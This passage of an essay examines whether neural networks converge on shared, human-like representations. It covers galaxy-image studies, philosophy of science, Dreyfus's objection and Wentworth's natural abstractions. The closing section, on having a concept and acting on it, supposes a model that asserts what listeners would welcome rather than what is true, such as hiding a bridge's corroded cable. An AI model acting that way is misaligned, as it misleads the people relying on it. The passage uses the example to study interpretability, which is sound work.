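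The study then compared the networks' representations of optical images with another network's representations of the same galaxies' spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. Networks that captured the physical quantities better had higher neighbour overlap with the spectral network, even after allowing for size and design. The trend was only borderline when similarity was measured with CKA. In a separate comparison of 21 pairs of image networks, removing the directions that carried the physical quantities always lowered similarity, while removing random directions did not.

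This is the best evidence so far for a common world as the cause, because a spectrum looks almost nothing like a picture and no human description connects the two. But here too, the later results come from a selected group of networks. Neighbour overlap rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons across all the networks, but in only 9 of 27 within the DINOv3 family. Borrell and colleagues left that family out of the later tests because its smaller networks had learned to imitate one large network.

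*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether shared geometry also makes representations interchangeable, using 36 networks and four pairings of sky surveys. In all 139 comparisons, the networks agreed more than chance at some layer, though larger networks did not agree more. Most of the neighbour overlap remained after the researchers removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so the networks must share other information about the galaxies too.

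They then fitted a linear predictor of redshift to the representations of one survey's images and applied it to the other survey's images of the same galaxies. Within a survey, the average $R^2$ was 0.503. Across surveys, every $R^2$ was negative (median −1.43), which is worse than always guessing the average redshift.

The predictor could fail this way even if the geometry were identical. If infrared images added the same offset to every galaxy's vector, the distances between vectors would stay the same but the predictor would be wrong for every galaxy. The result is evidence against a code for redshift that works unchanged across instruments, but Huh and colleagues' comparison of kernels doesn't require such a code.

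### Convergent realism

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth. The best-known support for this view is the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s. According to this argument, scientific theories predict so well that their success would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of successful theories that turned out to be false. Chemists had explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and physicists had treated heat as a fluid and light as waves in an ether. If so many successful theories were false, success is weak evidence that current ones are true.

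The analogy between scientific theories and networks is imperfect, and most of the differences weaken the case for the Platonic hypothesis. A theory is especially credible when it predicts new kinds of phenomena, but researchers usually test a network on data like its training data. The galaxy results are a partial exception, because networks trained on everyday pictures captured properties of galaxies, which rarely appeared in the training data of most of these networks.

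Networks can also succeed at the same task with different representations. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks that learned handwritten digits in different orders became almost equally accurate, but their representations stayed different. The difference had not shrunk after 50,000 training updates, although only five pairs of networks were trained that long. Agreement does not guarantee correctness either, since most of the chemists who believed in phlogiston agreed with one another and were wrong.

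The philosopher John Worrall offered a reply to Laudan that may suit networks better. As *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) explains, Worrall distinguished the entities in a theory, which scientists often abandon, from its mathematical structure, which tends to survive. For example, scientists kept Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light after they abandoned the ether. On this view, called structural realism, networks might capture the relations between things without capturing what the things are.

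However, this comparison makes the evidence from networks look stronger than it is. Fresnel's equations survived intact, while *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* found that convergence weakened as the test required distances to match more closely. A structural idealist would add that people impose structures on experience because those structures are useful. Agreement between networks trained on human records cannot settle whether the shared structure comes from the world or from people.

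### What a representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores cannot show what a network's states represent. They use the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Suppose the same internal state occurs when a network is shown a dog and when it is shown a horse in poor light. The state might represent "dog", in which case the network is mistaken about the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case the network is never mistaken. The state has the same causes on both interpretations.

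A second network that responded in the same way would have the same kernel, so the two would get a perfect similarity score. That score would still not show which interpretation was right, so it could not establish that either network represented the world correctly.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie the content of a state to its function. In biological versions, a state represents dogs if it evolved to guide behaviour towards dogs. Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions to come from learning, so it can apply to a neural network.

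This is the best defence of the Platonic reading. If training corrected a classifier every time it labelled a horse as a dog, there is a standard by which that label is an error. The defence is less clear for a language model, because training corrects it for predicting the wrong word, not for being wrong about animals. The defence also relies on facts about training and about how later layers use the state, so agreement alone is not enough to establish the Platonic reading.

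Relations between states can narrow down their content further. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched image categories to words using only the similarities within each modality, with no paired examples. Their classifier assigned 51.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images to the correct category out of ten, compared with 10 per cent by chance. A rich enough pattern of relations can therefore distinguish dogs from horses. But the experiment allowed only ten candidate meanings, so it could not have distinguished "dog" from "dog, or horse in poor light".

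The disjunction problem is separate from the inflated scores that Gröger and colleagues found in large networks, although Landau and Keren also present those scores as a practical consequence of it. Shuffling the inputs can correct for chance similarity, but the disjunction problem would remain even if two networks agreed perfectly and none of that agreement were due to chance.

### Relations and human practice

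*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence and the mathematics, but rejects the reference to Plato. A kernel records only how inputs relate to one another, and Huh and colleagues' derivation ends in a table of how often events occur together. Neither requires ideal objects behind the data. The paper draws instead on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the members of a category such as games resemble one another in overlapping ways and need not all share one feature. On this reading, human practice, within physical limits, connects pictures with words, and the geometry that networks share reflects that changing practice at one point in time.

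Huh and colleagues can accept much of this. They mention in a footnote that some scholars read Plato's allegory as rejecting any true state of the world, and suggest that the joint distribution could be the Platonic reality. The remaining disagreement is partly testable. If human practice determines the geometry of representations, networks trained on the texts and pictures of different centuries should converge on different representations. The agreement between galaxy images and spectra favours the Platonic side, because human practice determines which instruments astronomers build but not which galaxies have similar spectra.

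### A more modest hypothesis

Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

1. Representations from different languages and modalities share a common structure.
2. The amount of shared structure is growing.
3. The shared structure represents the world accurately.
4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

They defend only the first claim, which they call the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, and reject the fifth. Separating the claims is useful because evidence for one may not support another. For example, accuracy could improve without any growth in agreement.

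One argument Ramidi and Scharp make against the fifth claim is that networks also share structure for things that don't exist. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and its Portuguese translation has the corresponding neighbours. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe the perceiver as much as the world. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both into the same water, it feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure differently. They argue that things occur together in human experience, and people reproduce these patterns in the texts and pictures they make.

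The best reply is that Huh and colleagues define reality as the events that generate the data, including people telling stories about dragons. An accurate model of those events should place dragons near serpents. Their mathematics also doesn't require the events to be fundamental. But this defence makes the hypothesis less ambitious, because "reality" then includes human culture, and agreement about culture need not reveal anything about nature.

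Ramidi and Scharp propose a test that could separate these possibilities. Researchers would build a simulated world with known hidden factors, generate images, sounds and descriptions from it, and train a separate network on each. They could then check whether the networks recover the hidden factors or merely agree with one another, and how the results change when one modality becomes noisier or leaves something out.

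### A separate world for each modality

Koepke and colleagues reject the idea that networks converge on a single endpoint. They compare networks to animals, each of which has its own *Umwelt*, the world as it perceives it. A tick's world consists of differences in temperature and a bat's of echoes, and neither is wrong. Likewise, image networks and language models arrange details differently, and neither arrangement would be wrong.

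A defender of the Platonic reading can answer that different modalities carry information about the same world. Differences between the networks' representations may reflect what each modality leaves out, in which case fuller data should bring them closer. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) supports this answer. It compares vision and language models on four collections, with captions ranging from short, noisy Wikipedia texts to long descriptions written by people. It finds that agreement still grows with capability among newer models when the captions are clean and informative.

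That weakens one argument against convergence, the apparent levelling-off among recent models. The study does not address finer differences, because it again uses the coarse test of ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs. Koepke and colleagues also found a gap even with very long captions, which suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation. The Umwelt view therefore describes current networks better at fine detail. It is less convincing as a claim about every possible network, because even a very long caption leaves out some of what is in a photograph.

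## Whether shared representations would be human ones

Even if networks settled on one way of arranging their inputs, people might arrange the same things differently. For example, two image networks could both place a photograph of a zebra next to one of a striped deckchair, while most people would put the zebra next to a horse.

Agreement between networks becomes informative about people once one of the networks is known to match them. Suppose rank-based RSA gives a score of $r$ between networks A and B, and a score of $s$ between A and human judgements of similarity. The score between B and the human judgements is then at least

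$$rs-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

If $r$ and $s$ are both 0.9, B must score at least 0.62. If both are 0.6, the minimum is −0.28, so a positive score isn't guaranteed. How well networks actually match people has to be measured separately. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies with conflicting results on whether larger language models match the brain better.

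### Dreyfus's objection

In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a network would be very unlikely to find the similarities that matter to people. To generalise, a trained network has to treat some new inputs as the same type of thing as its training examples, so it needs a standard of similarity. But any two things are alike, and different, in indefinitely many ways.

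Satosi Watanabe formalized this premise in the 1960s. If every possible grouping of a robin, a sparrow and a tractor counts as a property, the robin and the sparrow share two properties, which are membership in the group of just those two and membership in the group of all three. The robin and the tractor also share two. With $n$ objects, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ properties, so the robin resembles the sparrow more than it resembles the tractor only if some properties count for more than others.

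In an earlier essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart discussed networks that generalise in unexpected ways. They argued that a designer may call this a failure when the network may simply have been using a different definition of what counts as the same type of input. They compare this to the number sequences in intelligence tests. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles and with 7 if the gaps grow by one. Most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable, but they can't get it from the numbers alone. A designer can restrict a network to learning certain generalisations, but the brothers argue that it will then lack the common sense to adapt when the context changes.

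Dreyfus draws on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain human agreement by the human body. People are born with similar brains. Their bodies also affect what they encounter early and often, such as objects within reach, and what they find satisfying and so learn to repeat. A network without a front or back, or feelings about success and failure, lacks these influences. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that it might need human desires and emotions, and even a body that can be injured.

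Geoffrey Hinton trained an early network on family relationships, and some of its units corresponded roughly to features that people use, such as generation and nationality. Most units had no clear meaning. With some random starting weights, the network learned the relationships without any obvious use of the human features.

### What convergence does to the objection

An input has the same neighbours in two separately trained networks far more often than chance predicts. This counts against the idea that a network's standard of similarity is arbitrary, because such agreement would be rare if every standard were equally likely.

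But Dreyfus's argument doesn't depend on the standard being arbitrary. He accepts that the order and frequency of the examples affect how a network generalises, so he could expect networks with similar designs and data to generalise alike. He denies that their shared standard would be the human one, and agreement among networks can't show that it is.

Dreyfus's argument has held up better than his prediction that networks without bodies would seem "hopelessly stupid" to us in everyday situations. Language models have no bodies, but they now recognise what is relevant in a recipe, a quarrel or a contract well enough to give useful advice. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that they learned which things humans treat as similar from text by people who do have bodies. That is plausible, but it implies that a learner doesn't need a human body if it has enough records left by people who have one.

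### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A contrary view, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the world itself favours certain summaries, so very different minds should find the same ones. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out the hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* and later developed it with David Lorell.

Their standard example is a gas in a closed box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds and directions. After a short time, knowing roughly where each molecule started is useless for prediction, and only a few quantities still help: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth argues that the same would be true for an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas and not on the observer.

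The 2021 essay divides the hypothesis into three claims and proposes a test for each:

| Claim | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Abstractability: a short summary of a system contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world | Simulate a realistic system and measure how much information reaches distant parts |
| Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use | Check whether people recognise the summaries from the simulation |
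| Convergence: many kinds of mind learn the same summaries | Train different learners on the simulated system and look for the summaries inside them |

The studies of agreement between networks bear mainly on the third claim. They could all succeed while the second was false.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state mathematically when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. An example is the bias of a coin, meaning its probability of landing heads. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. A latent is natural for these two batches if it meets two conditions:

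- Mediation: once we know the latent, one batch tells us nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: either batch alone is enough to work out the latent.

The bias meets both, at least approximately. Other summaries of the coin meet only one:

| Summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the coin favours heads or tails | No, because the batches also share how strongly it does so | Yes, unless the coin is almost fair |
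| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| The full list of results in the first batch | Yes, trivially | No, because the second batch doesn't reveal it |

The word "approximately" is needed because no finite batch reveals the bias exactly. We can recover a coarsely rounded bias more reliably, but rounding leaves out a little of the information the batches share.

The central theorem is that any latent $M$ that meets the mediation condition determines every latent $R$ that meets the redundancy condition. We can calculate $R$ from either batch and always get the same value. Given $M$, the batches are independent, so the two calculated values are too. Two independent values can always be equal only if neither can vary, so knowing $M$ fixes $R$.

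Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the coin but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that meets the mediation condition must determine it. No weaker requirement on Alice's latent would guarantee this, since Bob could use the full list of results from either batch as his latent. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

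The theorem tolerates small errors. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ measure how far the latents fall short of mediation and redundancy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about $R$ that remains once we know $M$ is then

$$H(R\mid M)\le \epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips, assuming every bias was equally likely beforehand. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, so knowing it must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

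### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the observations and divide them into the same parts, and if each agent's latents account for everything that connects those parts. A natural latent must also exist, and sometimes none does. Suppose two weather stations each report rain or no rain and agree on three days out of four. Every combination of reports sometimes occurs, so no fact can be determined with certainty from the first station's report alone and also from the second's alone. The stations therefore have no exact natural latent, although people would readily say that both reflect the region's weather.

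Even when the assumptions hold, Bob may not have Alice's concept. The theorem guarantees only that his latents contain the information in hers. If he memorises every flip in a batch, he can work out the bias but may never have done so. In other cases the calculation might be infeasible, just as an encrypted message can determine the original text without letting anyone read it. Wentworth acknowledges in *The Plan* that the theory explains much more about which information must pass between parts of a system than about how a mind would represent it.

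Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect shared concepts. A natural latent is the smallest summary that meets the mediation condition, so a system with limited room for information should tend to use it. This argument is informal. It may also apply less to larger networks, which have more room for unnecessary detail, whereas the Platonic hypothesis predicts that larger networks agree more.

Another difficulty is that redundancy depends on how we describe the world. Suppose two gauges always show the same reading, either 1 or −1. Either gauge alone reveals the reading, so the information is redundant. We could instead describe the gauges by the sum of their readings, which is 2 or −2, and the difference, which is always 0. Only the sum then carries information, and nothing is redundant. A defender can reply that there is a physical reason to divide the world by place and time, because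 causes act locally. This is a good answer for gauges and gases, but it is less clear that it works for the parts of an argument or a friendship.

A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier essay, raised a related problem about scale. No one can tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom could be part of a cat. Larger pieces are enough to identify the animal, so "dog" can meet the redundancy condition only if one first chooses pieces of a suitable size.

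*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a weaker alternative, modelled on evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs developed similar shapes from very different ancestors because they faced similar pressures. Minds may likewise arrive at the same concepts when their environments and training are similar, and stop doing so when these change. The comparison seems apt because a shared environment does not always produce similar shapes; jellyfish live in the same water as sharks and look nothing like them. The weaker hypothesis also fits the evidence on networks better than the original, since agreement between networks varies with training objective and data.

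### Where the two views conflict

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words might refer to. They count this as evidence that minds converge on the same concepts. On Dreyfus's view, it would show only that babies and their parents have similar bodies. To decide between these explanations, we would need to observe minds with different bodies rather than more people.

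The answer may also depend on the concept. Temperature is a good summary of a gas for any observer, but "chair" seems to require creatures that sit. Even so, an alien that never sits could learn to recognise chairs by studying our houses, because people have made many objects of similar shape and height. An environment that includes people contains regularities that human concepts have produced, and an outsider could learn them.

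A commenter on *The Plan* argues that concepts such as "love" and "humor" may be natural for humans but much less so for an AI, because they depend on how a particular kind of mind works. The commenter adds that the way people's values change as they reflect on them also depends on the human mind. An AI could therefore learn what we value today and still extend it to new situations differently than we would.

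### Features that networks share and people do not

Adversarial examples are the clearest evidence that networks can share something non-human. These are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make a mistake. When the input is an image, the changes are usually invisible to people or seem unimportant to them, yet an image altered to mislead one network often misleads others trained separately. A reader responding to Wentworth's 2021 essay *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* cited such examples as a sign that networks and human perception have different built-in biases.

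The explanation Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 is that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict what is in them but that people don't notice. To test this, they slightly altered CIFAR-10 images so that the faint patterns in each one matched a different category from the one a person would see, then labelled the images according to the patterns. A new network trained only on these images classified about 44 per cent of normal test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The network designs that learned most from such images were also misled most often by altered images, as one would expect if different networks rely on the same patterns.

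This is close to what Dreyfus described. The networks had generalised, because the patterns worked on new photographs, but they did so by a similarity that people don't use.

Later work has narrowed the finding. Preetum Nakkiran showed in the same year that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns and don't carry over to other networks, so they reflect the faults of one network. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns that help image classifiers are of little use to networks trained without labels. The patterns may be shortcuts for one kind of training rather than something every good network would learn.

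The boundary between human and non-human features is also less sharp than it first seemed. In another 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two subtly altered images and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People were more likely than chance to choose the one that had been altered to make a network classify it as a cat. But the same year, Jenelle Feather and colleagues found large differences between networks and people. They created images and sounds that a network's late layers could not distinguish from natural ones. People often couldn't recognise them, and other networks tended to have trouble with the same ones, so some of the ways a network differs from people are also ways it differs from other networks.

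Wentworth could reply that patterns this faint aren't natural abstractions, because a little noise destroys them and they carry no information to distant parts of the world. That reply would protect his hypothesis, but it would mean a feature can recur across many networks without being natural in his sense. Agreement between networks would then be poor evidence for natural abstractions unless researchers also checked that the shared features survive noise.

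### Having a concept and acting on it

If AI models shared human concepts, safety researchers would know what to look for inside them. Wentworth's plan is to find a suitable concept among those an AI has already learned, then redirect the AI's search for solutions towards it. Convergence would help mainly with the first step. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a similar idea, in which developers build a system that aims at a model's own representation of human values, but calls it "far from a sufficient plan".

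Honesty shows why the second step doesn't follow from the first. Suppose two models each represent whether a statement is true and whether the listener would welcome it. Their representations are identical, so every similarity measure gives a perfect score. The first model asserts whatever is true, and the second asserts whatever is welcome:

| Statement about a bridge | True | Welcome | First model | Second model |
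|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passed today's inspection | Yes | Yes | Asserts it | Asserts it |
| One of its cables is corroded | Yes | No | Asserts it | Doesn't assert it |
| It will need no repairs this decade | No | Yes | Doesn't assert it | Asserts it |

If the training examples were all like the first row, they could not have made the models differ, and a test made up of similar examples would not distinguish them. The second model represents truth as well as the first does, but its answers don't depend on it.

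A real language model also has reason to represent honesty because it has to predict what both honest and dishonest people write. Finding the concept in many models would therefore be unsurprising and would not indicate that any of them was honest. The features in Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary are a milder example from real models, since their effects on the four models' outputs were only moderately similar.

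To find out which concept a model acts on, researchers have to examine cases where the candidate concepts lead to different answers, such as true but unwelcome statements. They can also change the representation of truth directly and see whether the model's answers change.
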